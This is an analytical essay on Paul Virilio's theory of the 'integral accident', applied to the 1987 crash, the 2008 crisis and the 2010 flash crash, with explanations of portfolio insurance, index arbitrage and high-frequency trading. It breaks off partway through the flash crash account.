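# Paul Virilio on automated trading and financial crashes as integral accidents

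## What Virilio meant by an integral accident

Paul Virilio (1932–2018), a French urbanist who wrote about speed and technology, held that every technology brings its own kind of accident, as ships bring shipwrecks and railways bring derailments. These accidents happen in one place, but what he called an integral accident spreads everywhere at once and sets off or contains other accidents. He thought that instantaneous electronic networks had made such an event possible. From the 1990s on, his recurring example was a stock market crash spread by computerised trading.

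Virilio spent part of his childhood in wartime Nantes. John Armitage's *Remembering Paul Virilio* quotes him recalling that one morning in 1940 he heard the Germans were in Orléans, and by noon he heard their trucks in his own streets. He later worked in stained glass, studied philosophy under Maurice Merleau-Ponty and taught architecture in Paris until 1998. He called himself a critic of the art of technology, never a social theorist.

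### The ship and the shipwreck

Virilio argued that anyone who acquires a tool also acquires a particular danger. In his 1986 essay *The Museum of Accidents*, he wrote that whoever invented the ship also invented the shipwreck, and that electricity likewise brought electrocution and the car brought the pile-up. The opening of a science museum at La Villette in Paris, a few weeks after the space shuttle Challenger exploded, prompted the essay. He complained that science museums display machines that work and hide the ones that fail.

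The claim has content because the accident is specific, with a form that the technology fixes in advance. Without that idea, it would be close to a truism, since nobody could be shipwrecked before there were ships. In *Pure War*, a book of conversations with Sylvère Lotringer first published in 1983, Virilio gave the example of the highway, which makes it possible for three hundred cars to collide in five minutes.

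Virilio also thought that people learn what a technology is from its accidents. In a 1997 interview with James Der Derian, a scholar of international relations, he called the accident "diagnostic of technology" and said that a sinking ship taught him more than a floating one. He explained why in *Unknown Quantity*, in a foreword he wrote for an exhibition of accidents in Paris. Borrowing an idea from the poet Paul Valéry, he wrote that when an instrument works well, its operation becomes automatic and its users stop noticing it until it fails.

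Virilio's own treatment of Challenger complicates this. He blamed the disaster on complacency at NASA and its absurdly low estimate of the risks. If he was right, the explosion exposed a fault in the organisation at least as much as a property of rockets. Similarly, a market crash may owe as much to the people who set up the trading as to the machines they use.

Virilio did not see himself as an opponent of technology. He did not expect a return to the Stone Age, and he wanted engineers and the public to think about the object and its accident together. In *Virilio, War, and Technology*, the American philosopher Douglas Kellner finds that Virilio's view is one-sided and often technophobic, and that it overlooks the democratic uses of computers and media. The criticism has some force here, because studying technologies through their failures does not by itself show how often they fail.

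### The quarrel with Aristotle

The examples rest on Aristotle's distinction between substance and accident. The substance of a thing is what it is in itself, while an accident is something that may or may not belong to it. A ship's color is an accident, because a red ship would still be a ship if its owner painted it blue. Aristotle concluded that there can be no science of accidents, because knowledge concerns what holds always or for the most part.

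In *Pure War*, Virilio reversed Aristotle's view by saying that the accident was becoming necessary and the substance relative and contingent. The possibility of sinking belongs to the ship as much as its hull does, so an account of ships that leaves out shipwrecks is incomplete. In the 1986 essay he added that it was time to refute Aristotle's dictum that there can be no science of the accident. Engineers had begun to use simulators to cause failures on purpose and study them, and he saw in this the beginnings of such a science.

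The reversal depends on two meanings of "accident". *Algorithmic Catastrophe*, an article in the philosophy journal *Parrhesia*, distinguishes an accident as a predicate of a substance, like the colour of a ship, from an accident as a contingent event, like a collision. On the article's reading, Virilio thinks the two meanings coincide in technological catastrophe. They do not coincide completely, because every ship can sink but most reach port. Virilio can fairly say that the liability to sink is essential to ships, but it does not follow that any particular wreck was necessary, or that the ship's design caused it. Likewise, an argument that automated markets are liable to a certain kind of crash is not evidence of what caused the crash on a given day.

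### From local to integral accidents

Virilio explained the next step most fully in a November 1997 interview, which Armitage published in 1999 as *From Modernism to Hypermodernism and Beyond*. He observed that the *Titanic* sank in a particular place, and that a train derails or a plane crashes in a particular place too. He explained this by speed. Ships, trains and planes move at relative speeds, which a faster vehicle can surpass, as the train surpassed the horse and the jet surpassed the train. Electromagnetic waves travel at the speed of light, which he called an absolute speed because nothing can surpass it. Once a society sends its messages at that speed, an event or a failure in one place can affect all the others almost immediately, so the accident is potentially general.

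Virilio gave two main examples, the collapse of a stock exchange and the radioactivity that would follow a nuclear conflict, and also mentioned a computer virus and the Chernobyl reactor. He told the interviewer that "the integral accident is the one that integrates all others." He later expanded on this definition in a second essay, *The Museum of Accidents* (2003), describing a planetary-scale accident that would incorporate many incidents and disasters in a chain reaction.

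The definition combines extent and composition, and an accident can have one without the other. For extent, Virilio often says "generalized", "general" or "global" where he might have said "integral". A brief worldwide failure of a single messaging service would have only extent. Composition is the way one accident draws in further accidents, which could happen entirely within one chemical plant during a run of explosions. According to Sean Cubitt's *Virilio and Total Thought* (2019), composition became more important as Virilio grew older. Cubitt traces how, in the later books, the train wreck, the atom bomb, the "information bomb" and the "genetic bomb" change from separate accidents into parts of a single catastrophe.

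The argument from speed is weaker than the examples make it look. Wind carried fallout from Chernobyl across Europe, so an accident can stop being local without spreading at anything near the speed of light. Speed is also not enough to cause a global accident. Telegraphs carried messages almost instantaneously in the nineteenth century, long before anyone worried about a global accident of information. A fast signal does damage only when a person or machine acts on it. For a fault to spread through a network, the places in it must be connected, many of those who receive the signal must respond in the same direction, and nothing must interrupt them. Virilio says little about these conditions, though his remark to Armitage that programmed trading amplifies every trend points to a mechanism of this kind.

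Virilio was careful to speak of a possibility. But in the same interview he praised the French revolutionary Saint-Just's saying that a people who can be oppressed are oppressed already, and took it to mean that the possibility is already the reality. By that reasoning, no number of years without a stock market crash could count against his claim. A fair test has to examine how actual crashes happened.

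### Speed as power

Virilio's interest in accidents grew out of his wider study of how speed affects power and society, which he called dromology, from the Greek *dromos*, a race or a running. Its founding text is *Speed and Politics* (1977). He summed up the idea for Armitage: "If time is money, as they say, then speed is power." He drew his evidence from history, in which cavalry, fleets, railways and faster ways of sending messages gave their owners command over slower people. He pictured every society as a pyramid with the highest speeds at the top, and thought wealth followed the same hierarchy.

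Virilio wanted a political economy of speed that would study who commands the fastest movement and information, much as economists study who commands wealth. Armitage stresses in *Beyond Postmodernism?* that Virilio was adding speed to wealth, not claiming that it had replaced wealth. Finance is an obvious place to apply the idea, since a trader who learns a price or places an order before others can turn that lead directly into money.

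Speed also takes time away from other people, a point Kellner draws from Virilio's writing on war and politics. Faster weapons and faster news leave less time for the discussion and consensus-building that politics consists of. Military computers likewise give officers less and less time to respond to an alarm, until the equipment could cause a catastrophe by itself. Cubitt applies the idea to markets, where financial software now works in milliseconds, far too fast for people to perceive.

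Virilio did not resolve a tension in this idea. If speed is power, whoever owns the fastest system is in command, but when that system is faster than anyone's judgement, its owner is not fully in command and may be as surprised as everyone else by what it does. Both can be true of the same firm at different moments, which is perhaps why the market suited him so well as an example.

An index future is a contract whose value follows a share index. Traders buy and sell it separately from the shares. Program trading means buying or selling a basket of shares at once, usually by computer and often by a preset rule. High-frequency trading is automated trading in which computers place and cancel orders within thousandths or millionths of a second.

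### Four marks of an integral accident

Virilio never set out criteria for an integral accident, and he would probably have disliked doing so. He told Armitage that philosophy was a mere subdivision of literature, and Armitage notes that Virilio relied on "the obvious quality of the implicit" rather than explanations. Kellner also finds no systematic theory of technology in Virilio's books.

The meaning of Virilio's terms shifts. In *Cyberwar, God And Television*, a 1994 interview with the artist Louise Wilson, the "big accident" is the day when virtual reality becomes more powerful than actual reality, which has nothing to do with a chain of failures. In the Armitage interview, the integral accident is variously an ecological disaster that ends modernity, the total destruction of the world by nuclear weapons, and a stock exchange crash. Virilio also credits Aristotle in the 2003 essay with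 calling time the "accident of accidents", but in a passage from the 1990s that Kellner quotes, he attributes the phrase to Epicurus.

Whether a financial crash counts as an integral accident depends on the sense of the term. If an integral accident must end modernity, no financial crash has ever come close. Virilio used a more modest sense when he talked about markets, and it suggests four criteria for testing a crash. Virilio did not list these criteria himself; they are reconstructed from his essays and interviews, and from his commentators.

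1. The accident comes with the technology. Share prices collapsed in 1929 without any computers, so a steep fall is not enough. The crash must owe its form to the way the trading system works.
2. It is not local. The disturbance must travel beyond the exchange or the market where it began.
3. It sets off other accidents. Further things must break as a result, such as firms, lenders or other trading systems. The same fall in prices showing up on many screens does not count.
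4. It outruns human decision. The people responsible must have too little time to understand what is happening and stop it before the damage is done.

The sinking of the *Titanic* fits only part of the list. It was an accident only a ship could have, but it happened in one place, took no other ship down, and left the crew more than two hours to act.

The four points are not equally well supported. Virilio repeated the link between accident and technology for decades in almost the same words, and he contrasted local and global accidents throughout his interviews of the 1990s. The requirement that an accident set off others rests on the definition he gave Armitage and on the chain reaction in the 2003 essay. The point about human decision has the least support in these texts. It comes mainly from Kellner's account of how speed displaces deliberation. The closest passage in Virilio's own words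 is in the foreword to *Unknown Quantity*, where he warns against accepting that the accident itself should become automatic.

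## The 1987 crash and program trading

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, lost 508 points, or 22.6% of its value. Its worst one-day loss in 1929 was about 13%. Futures on the S&P 500, a broader index, fell further than the shares, losing nearly 29% according to Bookstaber (2017) in *This Is the End*. He writes that the program trading that normally kept futures and shares in line could not keep up with the selling in the futures pit.

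Price reporting also fell behind. The New York Stock Exchange's tape, which published each trade, could handle 900 trades a minute. By late afternoon it was running two and a quarter hours late, according to McKenzie Wark's essay *Virtual Geography*. Anyone relying on the tape at the close saw prices from before two o'clock.

### How selling passed between the markets

Two computerised strategies feature in almost every later account of the crash. The more novel one, portfolio insurance, offered pension funds and other large investors a way to limit their losses without buying an insurance policy. The fund chose a floor below which its wealth must not fall, and a formula set how much it could hold in shares as its wealth moved towards or away from that floor.

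In a simplified version, a fund has wealth of 100 and a floor of 80, so its cushion is 20. Its rule is to hold three times the cushion in shares, so it holds 60 in shares and 40 in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth 54 and the fund's wealth is 94. The cushion has shrunk to 14 and the target for shares to 42, so the fund must sell 12. If prices then fall another 10%, it must sell again.

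| | Wealth | Cushion | Shares before trading | Target | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| After a 10% fall | 94 | 14 | 54 | 42 | 12 |
| After a further 10% fall | 89.8 | 9.8 | 37.8 | 29.4 | 8.4 |

In general, a fund that holds E in shares at a multiple of m sells (m − 1) × r × E after a fall of r. It sells nothing at a multiple of one, and more as the multiple rises. Most portfolio insurance in 1987 used a formula from option pricing and had no fixed multiple, but it also sold shares as prices fell. The strategy only works if the fund can trade while prices are falling. A sudden drop of one third would cost the fund in the example 20, its entire cushion, before it could sell anything.

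One fund that sells when prices fall does no harm to the market, but many funds doing so can, because their sales lower the prices to which they are all responding. Suppose that each 1% fall sets off enough selling to lower prices by another 0.5%. That second fall causes a third fall of 0.25%, and so on, until the total approaches 2%. If each 1% fall sets off a further 1%, the total has no limit, and the decline stops only when new buyers appear or trading halts.

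The other strategy, index arbitrage, exploits small gaps between the price of an index future and the price of the shares in the index. Portfolio insurers preferred to sell futures, which were cheaper and quicker to trade than hundreds of separate shares. Their selling could push the future down to, say, 290 while the shares still cost 300. An arbitrageur would then buy the future, sell the shares and keep the difference, minus costs. This supported the price of the future and lowered the price of the shares, so selling that began in Chicago spread to New York. Lower share prices required the insurers to sell more futures.

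"Program trading", which people often blamed for the crash as if it were a single thing, included two strategies with different effects. Portfolio insurance added selling. Arbitrage moved that selling from the futures market to the stock market, because arbitrageurs bought the futures that portfolio insurers were selling and sold shares. When the arbitrageurs could no longer keep up on 19 October, futures lost those buyers and fell far below the shares, and to that extent the futures market suffered from too little program trading.

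### Virilio's remarks, 1995 to 2001

Virilio used the market crash as an image, mostly in interviews, and did not analyse the mechanics of program trading. He was more cautious about the crash than his reputation suggests.

In *Speed and Information* (1995), an article for the French monthly *Le Monde diplomatique*, Virilio predicted that worldwide telecommunications would bring a generalized accident of a kind nobody had yet seen. He was writing eight years after the 1987 crash, so he cannot have counted it as one. He advised readers to watch out when they heard talk of a "financial bubble", a metaphor that made him think of a cloud like the one from Chernobyl. He also called for a new kind of deterrence against the damage done by unlimited information, just as nuclear weapons had required deterrence, but did not say how it would work.

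Comparing a bubble to a radioactive cloud is misleading, because fallout drifts over people who had nothing to do with the reactor, while many of the investors who lost money in October 1987 had helped to push prices up. Economists use the word "bubble" for prices that rise because buyers expect them to go on rising, which can take months or years and needs no fast machinery. American share prices rose by 31.4% in the first nine months of 1987, according to *Why Stock Markets Crash*, a book by the physicist Didier Sornette, and some commentators thought this rise was the real cause of the October fall.

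In an interview with Der Derian published in 1997, Virilio said that in program trading "there is the image of the general accident". He meant a "virtual" accident that might strike information networks of every sort. He could compare it only to the stock market crash, an analogy he called "not sufficient", and he admitted that people did not yet understand this "negative innovation" very well. On this account, the 1987 crash was a first but poor hint of the general accident. In an interview with Niels Brügger, reprinted in *Virilio Live* (2001), he emphasized control and held that in program trading the machine decides.

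Virilio made this claim most boldly in November 1997, when he told Armitage that the collapse of the stock exchange was "a nice icon for the integral accident". His reason was that a very small occurrence could change everything when the speed of quotations and programmed trading "spreads and enhances any trend instantaneously". He then called what had happened in South East Asia a few weeks earlier an integral accident, but corrected himself to "almost".

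The Asian crisis had begun in July 1997, when Thailand stopped defending its currency's fixed exchange rate. Over the next few months currencies fell across the region, and banks and companies that had borrowed in dollars could not repay. In late October the crisis spread to the Hong Kong stock market. On 27 October the Dow fell 554 points, about 7%, and triggered the circuit breakers that American exchanges had introduced after 1987. It was the first time they had halted the whole market.

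The Asian crisis fits Virilio's explanation badly, though it is easy to see why it impressed him. It took months to spread, mainly through debts and exchange rates, and programmed trading had little to do with it. But it was a chain of accidents, in which falling currencies broke banks and failing banks broke firms. If an integral accident is one that contains others, the Asian crisis comes closer than the 1987 crash does, although it owed much less to computers.

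### The Brady report

The best evidence for Virilio's view of 1987 comes from the task force that President Reagan appointed under Nicholas Brady, an investment banker, to explain the crash. In its January 1988 report, the task force traced the start of the decline to the week before the crash, when the government announced a large trade deficit and a congressional committee proposed a tax change that would discourage takeovers. The fall in prices then triggered selling by portfolio insurers, who sold regardless of price, and by a few mutual funds whose customers wanted their money back.

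By the close on Friday 16 October, the portfolio insurers' formulas required them to sell at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other professional traders could guess that the rest was coming, and many sold ahead of it on Monday. The insurers sold about $4 billion in futures that day, roughly 40% of the volume excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. The task force concluded that shares, index futures and options had become one market in practice, even though they had different exchanges and regulators.

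Virilio was right that computerised rules could amplify a fall and carry it from one market to another. He was also right to say "any trend", since portfolio insurance buys as prices rise. After a 10% gain, the fund in the example would have to buy 12 more in shares. The crash also fits his idea that speed is power, because traders who could sell before the insurers did gained at the insurers' expense.

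The word "instantaneously" is harder to defend. Other traders could anticipate the insurers' sales on Monday because the insurers had been too slow to sell the week before. On Monday itself, the late tape left investors guessing at prices, which gave them a good reason to sell. The crash took a whole trading day and followed three days of heavy losses. People also made many more of the decisions than Virilio told Brügger. Traders in the Chicago pit shouted their orders to one another, and the managers of insured funds could depart from the formula, as the backlog suggests some of them did. The managers of the New York exchange had time to consider closing it and decided to keep it open.

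The crash set off few further accidents, though it came close to setting off more. On Tuesday the clearing house of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange was hours late in paying about $1.5 billion to two large brokers, and some banks grew reluctant to lend to securities firms. The Federal Reserve announced that it would supply the financial system with cash, and it pressed banks to keep lending. Hong Kong closed its stock exchange for the rest of the week, and its futures market needed a rescue. But the American economy kept growing, and the Dow ended 1987 slightly higher than it began. The episode might have been much worse without the central bank, which Virilio leaves out of his account of how accidents spread.

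### Markets without computers

If program trading caused the crash, markets with little of it should have fallen less. The finance economist Richard Roll compared 23 national markets in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988). All of them fell that month, 19 by more than 20%. In local currency, the United States had the fifth-smallest loss, while Hong Kong lost about 46% and Australia about 42%.

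Roll counted five countries where computer-directed trading was common: Canada, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. Their markets fell by about 21% on average, against 28% for the other eighteen. He concluded that if computerised trading had any effect, it had reduced the decline. How strongly a country's market usually moved with the rest of the world best explained the size of its fall.

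This is strong evidence that a market could collapse without program trading, but weaker evidence that program trading did no harm in New York. The five countries had some of the largest and most active stock markets, which may have protected them for other reasons. Japan, which lost only 13%, also accounts for much of the gap, and the other four fell by about 23% on average. Computers could also have worsened the fall in one country and so frightened investors in countries without program trading. American prices had already dropped sharply on Friday, before the Asian markets opened on Monday.

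Roll found that the severe falls of 19 October began in Asian markets other than Japan, then reached Europe, North America and finally Tokyo. The crash therefore went round the world roughly in the order in which the exchanges opened. This contradicts the common account, given by Bookstaber, that panic spread from New York around the globe overnight. Virilio thought that a single world time was coming to dominate local time, but in October 1987 local opening hours still strongly influenced when each market fell.

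These findings support Virilio's claim that the crash was not local, since it hit countries with very different ways of trading, but they weaken his claim that programmed trading caused it. Fast news and nervous investors seem to have been enough to spread the crash, so programmed trading cannot be the general explanation. It more plausibly explains why the fall in New York was so sudden. Sornette's *Why Stock Markets Crash* reports that, despite much research, no clear single cause has emerged.

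Virilio also left out the conditions under which feedback turns into a crash. Portfolio insurers had followed their rules for years, through many bad days that did not end in a crash. By October 1987, after a long rise in prices, they managed at least $60 billion in shares, and too few buyers were ready to buy what they would need to sell. Political decisions mattered as well. Financial Afrik's *Archives d'Afrique* (2013), a retrospective on the crash, blames faster information and complex new products together with deregulation, including the opening of the London market to foreign firms. Virilio's explanation covers the faster information and some of the products, but hardly the deregulation. *Accidentology*, a critical survey of his work, similarly complains that he prefers suggestion to empirical detail and studies the political economy of speed without that of wealth. During the 2008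 crisis, Virilio still held to the example, telling the radio journalist Antoine Mercier that the right comparison was with 1987, not 1929.

### Wark on Black Monday

Wark, a media theorist then working in Australia, treated the crash more carefully in *Virtual Geography* (1994), which sets it beside the fall of the Berlin Wall, the Tiananmen Square protests and the Gulf War. She calls all four "weird global media events", meaning that the media helped determine how they turned out as well as reporting them. Traders in 1987 acted on news and prices from elsewhere, and their trades became news and prices for others.

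Wark's main debt to Virilio is the word "vector", which she says she lifted from his writings. In geometry it means a line of fixed length and direction but no fixed position. She uses it for any path along which information, people or weapons can travel, such as a telephone network, whose technical properties are fixed although it can connect almost any two places. The rest of her framework comes largely from Marxist writers. She argues that capital drives the development of vectors harder than any other force but does not fully control them, and the crash is her example of the trouble vectors can cause capital. Her account supplies some of the political economy of wealth that Virilio neglected.

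Wark also gives technology a smaller role than Virilio does. In *Vector, Site and Event* (2002), an intellectual autobiography, she denies that her approach is technological determinism, since a vector opens up possibilities without settling which will happen. She also recalls that stock markets had crashed before, often with international effects. The speed at which information could circle the planet struck her as new in 1987, as did program trading, which added "new levels of automated intelligence -- and stupidity" to the market.

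Wark ends her account of 19 October 1987 away from the exchanges. She writes that for a great many people it was just another Monday. They went to work, or had no work to go to, and perhaps noticed that the newspaper headline was two centimetres taller than usual.

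## The 2008 financial crisis and The Great Accelerator

On 15 September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and share prices fell steeply around the world over the next month. On 18 October the French newspaper *Le Monde* ran an interview with Virilio by Gérard Courtois and Michel Guerrin. Armitage (2008) posted Patrice Riemens's English translation to an internet mailing list under the title *Paul Virilio on the Financial Crisis*. Virilio had once said that the stock market crash was a "not sufficient" analogy for the general accident, and that the Asian crisis was "almost" an integral accident. In the interview he called the crash of 2008 "the perfect 'integral accident'".

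### The Le Monde interview

Virilio called the crash an integral accident because its effects spread far and wide and it incorporated "the representation of all other accidents". This is weaker than his 1997 definition, in which the integral accident integrates the other accidents themselves. A crash can remind people of an accident such as Chernobyl without causing another one. He may have been thinking of *Ce qui arrive* (*Unknown Quantity*), his 2002 exhibition in Paris, which he said had included a stock exchange crash. He said he still wanted a permanent museum of major accidents, to help people face them and not to frighten them.

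In the interview, Virilio used "speed" to mean people reacting at the same moment, and he did not mention automated trading. He saw a short "technical" phase, in which banks failed and shares fell, followed by a phase of hysteria. He argued that social classes had once shared opinions, but that the whole world now shared emotions, as it had after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Asian tsunami of 2004.

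Virilio agreed that some people had made obscene profits, but thought it reductionist to stop there, because an economy of wealth had become an economy of speed. This fits badly with Armitage's reading, in which Virilio was adding speed to wealth rather than replacing wealth with speed. Three months later Virilio returned to the more cautious view, telling Mercier that there could be no political economy of wealth without a political economy of speed.

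The crash had killed almost nobody, but Virilio counted the hundreds of thousands of people who would lose their homes as its victims. He grouped them with refugees, exiles and the billion people he thought would have to move by 2040. The comparison conveys how much people suffered, but it obscures the order of events, because many American homeowners had defaulted well before the crash and their defaults helped to cause it.

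He also feared for the state, the guarantor of last resort. He said that if share prices kept falling, the state would go bankrupt and nations would fall into chaos. But when the interviewers asked whether he believed in chaos, he said no. He called that position untenable and intellectually arrogant, and said the worst could be avoided.

### Slow causes and a fast panic

The official American inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), described a slower process. It concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that people had ignored the warning signs. It blamed reckless financial firms, heavy borrowing by households and Wall Street, and weak regulation, including the Federal Reserve's failure to curb "toxic mortgages". KUNC's *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis, report concludes* (2011) also quotes the commission's complaint that firms held too little capital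 and depended too much on short-term funding.

These weaknesses took years to build up. Lenders gave mortgages to people who could not afford them and sold the loans to banks, which bundled thousands of them into securities. Rating agencies gave many of the securities their highest grade. While house prices rose, borrowers who struggled to pay could sell the house or take out a new loan. Prices peaked in 2006, defaults rose, and by the summer of 2007, more than a year before Lehman failed, investors had stopped trusting the securities.

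Computers had a part in this because banks and rating agencies used statistical models to estimate how many loans would go bad. Many of the models made too little allowance for a nationwide fall in house prices, and running them on slower computers would not have corrected the error.

The commission's six Democrats endorsed its conclusions and its four Republicans dissented, some of them objecting that the majority's explanation was too broad. The two sides disagreed about regulation, housing policy and the worldwide supply of credit, but neither treated automated trading as a main cause.

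Virilio could reply that the panic was fast even if its causes were slow. The investment bank Bear Stearns is an example. At the end of 2007 it had $11.8 billion of its own capital and $383.6 billion of liabilities, so a 3% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out the capital. It borrowed as much as $70 billion overnight, so it had to find lenders again every day. When lenders pulled back in March 2008, Bear's cash reserve fell from about $18 billion on a Monday to $2 billion by Thursday night. That Sunday, a rival agreed to buy the firm with help from the Federal Reserve.

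The example supports a better argument than the one he made in *Le Monde*. A bank that uses overnight loans to fund mortgages, which may take thirty years to pay back, depends on lenders who can withdraw their money far faster than the bank can sell its assets. Virilio calls the crisis "an accident of tempo" in Mercier and Virilio's *Il faudra demain une politique rythmologique* (2010), the transcript of the January 2009 radio interview. The phrase describes this mismatch well, but he was talking about the tempo of progress in general and did not mention overnight borrowing.

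Synchronised emotion explains less of the panic than Virilio supposed. Even a calm lender who hears that others are withdrawing their money has good reason to do the same, because the first to do so get all their money back and the last may not. Bank customers in the 1930s reasoned the same way and queued for their money. The authorities could also use fast communication to act together. On 8 October 2008, ten days before the interview appeared, the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and four other central banks cut interest rates at the same time, though shares went on falling.

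Rhuthmos' *Réflexions sur une rythmique de l'apocalypse* (2010), a hostile open letter about the radio interview, concedes that panic can now develop almost instantly but objects that Virilio never explains why faster interaction should be harmful in itself. The collapse of Bear Stearns supports this objection. Lenders could ruin the firm in a week because it had so little capital and so much debt due the next day. A firm with more capital and longer loans would have had time to respond to the same news.

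### Cars, newspapers and states

On the radio, Virilio connected the crisis to computers, calling 1987 the first crash of the computer system and 2008 its repetition twenty years later. His history was imprecise because he conflated program trading with the linking of banks by computer and with London's "Big Bang", the deregulation of share dealing in 1986. He also said that price quotations now moved so fast that only electronic systems could manage them. That describes share trading better than mortgage securities, many of which hardly traded at all once investors lost confidence in them.

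Virilio was more convincing about how one accident led to another. He traced a chain reaction from housing in 2007 to the carmakers General Motors, Chrysler and Ford in 2008, and then to newspapers such as the *Chicago Tribune*, and he expected it to reach politics and military strategy. The carmakers belong in the chain, because the crisis cut off loans to car buyers, and General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009. The newspapers fit less well, because the internet had been taking their advertising for years and the *Tribune*'s owner had taken on heavy debt in a 2007 buyout. Even so, the 2008 crisis set off far more accidents than the 1987 crash.

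Virilio's warning about the state came partly true. In September 2008 Ireland guaranteed its banks' debts, and two years later the cost of saving them helped push the state into an international rescue. But Virilio had predicted that the danger would come from falling share prices, whereas it came from bank debts, and Ireland did not descend into chaos. The letter in *Rhuthmos*, dated January 2010, mocked him because the great final crash had not arrived. This was a little unfair, since he had denied that the worst was unavoidable, and also premature, since Greece needed its first rescue that May.

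Virilio developed the theme of shared fear in *L'administration de la peur* (Virilio and Richard, 2010), a book of conversations that lists contagious stock market crises with terrorism and pandemics among the fears that now surround people everywhere. Karatzogianni and Robinson, in *Virilio's Parting Song*, draw two claims about finance from the book. The first is that markets need confidence, which takes time to build, and the obsession with speed in markets does not allow that time. The second is that banks keep growing until nobody can bail them out. This had already happened in Iceland, where the three largest banks, with assets several times the country's annual output, collapsed within days in October 2008 and the state could not afford to save them whole. The banks' size and foreign debts explain the collapse better than speed does.

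Critical criminology, which studies the crimes of the powerful, offers another reading of 2008 using Virilio's terms "substance" and "accident". The substance is "power crime", harmful conduct by people with enough influence to stop the law from treating it as criminal, and the credit crisis is the accident that comes with it. Fast-moving finance helps to hide the conduct because prices and ratings take the place of the houses and incomes behind them. This reading includes the bankers and politicians who are mostly missing from Virilio's account, and it agrees with the commission's finding of a breakdown in accountability and ethics. It is weakest on the role of speed, since a lender can invent a borrower's income without acting quickly.

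### The Great Accelerator

In *Le grand accélérateur* (2010; translated as *The Great Accelerator*, 2012), Virilio returned to the subject of machines. The last of the book's three essays groups market trading with the sprinter Usain Bolt and CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. All three are examples of a hunt for ever smaller units of time. Virilio calls this way of measuring time "nanochronology".

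Virilio's comparison with CERN is colourful but does not help his argument about accidents. He raises the possibility that the collider might create a black hole, a danger that physicists had examined and dismissed. The collider's serious accident, in September 2008, was local. A faulty electrical connection led to a helium leak in the tunnel, and the collider stood idle for more than a year.

In *The Insecurity of History*, an extract from *The Great Accelerator*, Virilio (2011) describes the "casino economy" as an "infernal machine that is impossible to stop" before a systemic crash. This seems to conflict with his denial two years earlier that the worst was unavoidable. He may not regard a systemic crash as the worst that could happen, but in the sentence quoted here he compares it to the shipwreck of the original Ark, by which he means the Earth.

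In the extract, Virilio also proposed a remedy, a "Ministry of the Times" that would protect the time people need to act conscientiously. He quoted with approval a French politician who had complained that parliament was rushing its laws, but he did not say what the ministry would do about markets. Circuit breakers are a modest version of the same idea because they force traders to wait, and they are evidence that people can stop automated trading, at least temporarily.

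Fast trading contradicts another of Virilio's favourite claims, that real time has triumphed over real space and distance no longer matters. Even light needs about four thousandths of a second to travel from Chicago to New York, and a computer can place an order in a fraction of that time. Trading firms therefore paid to put their machines in the same building as the exchange's. As the market became faster, a few metres or kilometres mattered more. Fast trading does, however, fit very well with Virilio's idea that speed is power.

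The book also refers to "hyperactive flash trading", a doubtful choice of words because flash trading meant a particular practice in the United States. When an exchange could not fill an order at the best available price, it briefly showed the order to selected traders, who could fill it themselves, before sending it to a competitor. Courthouse News' *Flash Trading Called a Penalty on Orders* describes a head start of up to one second over the public. In September 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, proposed to ban the practice. The SEC's *Elimination of Flash Order Exception From Rule 602 of Regulation NMS* explains that the legal exception that allowed it had originated on manual trading floors, where quotations were considered too "ephemeral" to publish.

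Virilio seems to have used "flash trading" to mean high-frequency trading in general, as many journalists did. Because of this mistake, he missed a clear example of power that comes from being first. Flash orders gave some traders a lead because of a rule about who could see what information. They also show that such power can come from a regulation older than the computers used to exploit it.

In November 2012, Times Higher Education's reviewer similarly complained that Virilio often leaves his terms undefined in *The Great Accelerator* and does not analyse his examples at any length. The reviewer still found the book exciting, enjoyed its frantic pace, which suits the subject, and recommended it to final-year students as a starting point for their own thinking. That recommendation seems about right for the pages on finance, which do not explain how an order reaches an exchange.

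Virilio wrote *The Great Accelerator* soon after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and he discusses it in the book. He treats the 1987 crash as the first alarm and the flash crash as a further warning. *Accidentology* calls the flash crash a harbinger of the integral accident. But if the 2008 crash was already the perfect integral accident, it is hard to see how a later crash could be a harbinger of one. Virilio did not address this difficulty. He may have been more drawn to the flash crash because it involved the trading machines he had been warning about since the 1990s, even though hundreds of thousands of people lost their homes in the 2008 crash.

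## The 2010 flash crash and later uses of Virilio's idea

Share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because investors were worried about Greek government debt. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, an investment manager started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its large share portfolio against further falls. Thirteen minutes later the futures were falling steeply, but by 3.08 they had regained nearly all of the loss.

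The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission took five months to reconstruct what had happened. Their joint report did not name the seller, but the sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote in the London Review of Books in 2011 that traders seemed convinced it was Waddell & Reed, a firm in Kansas City.

### How the crash unfolded

The selling program counted the contracts traded in the previous minute and sold 9% of that number, whatever the price. This works well when heavy trading means that many people want to buy, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts among themselves. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program aims to sell 1,800 in the next. If traders then resell those contracts to one another until the volume reaches 100,000, it aims to sell 9,000, although no new buyer has appeared.

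High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. They prefer not to hold large positions, so at about 2.41 they began to sell. In one 14-second period, they bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Investigators called this "hot potato" trading. Index arbitrage carried the selling to the stock market, as it had in 1987.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses confidential records of every trade in these futures to compare 6 May with the three days before it. The traders who acted as middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The fastest of them kept trading in the same pattern as prices fell, while the slower market makers changed their behaviour. This contradicts the popular belief that trading machines suddenly went out of control. In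 an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse.

By 2:45:28 p.m., futures had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes. The remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number available that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading resumed with an auction, as it did at the start of each day. Buyers returned and the price began to rise.

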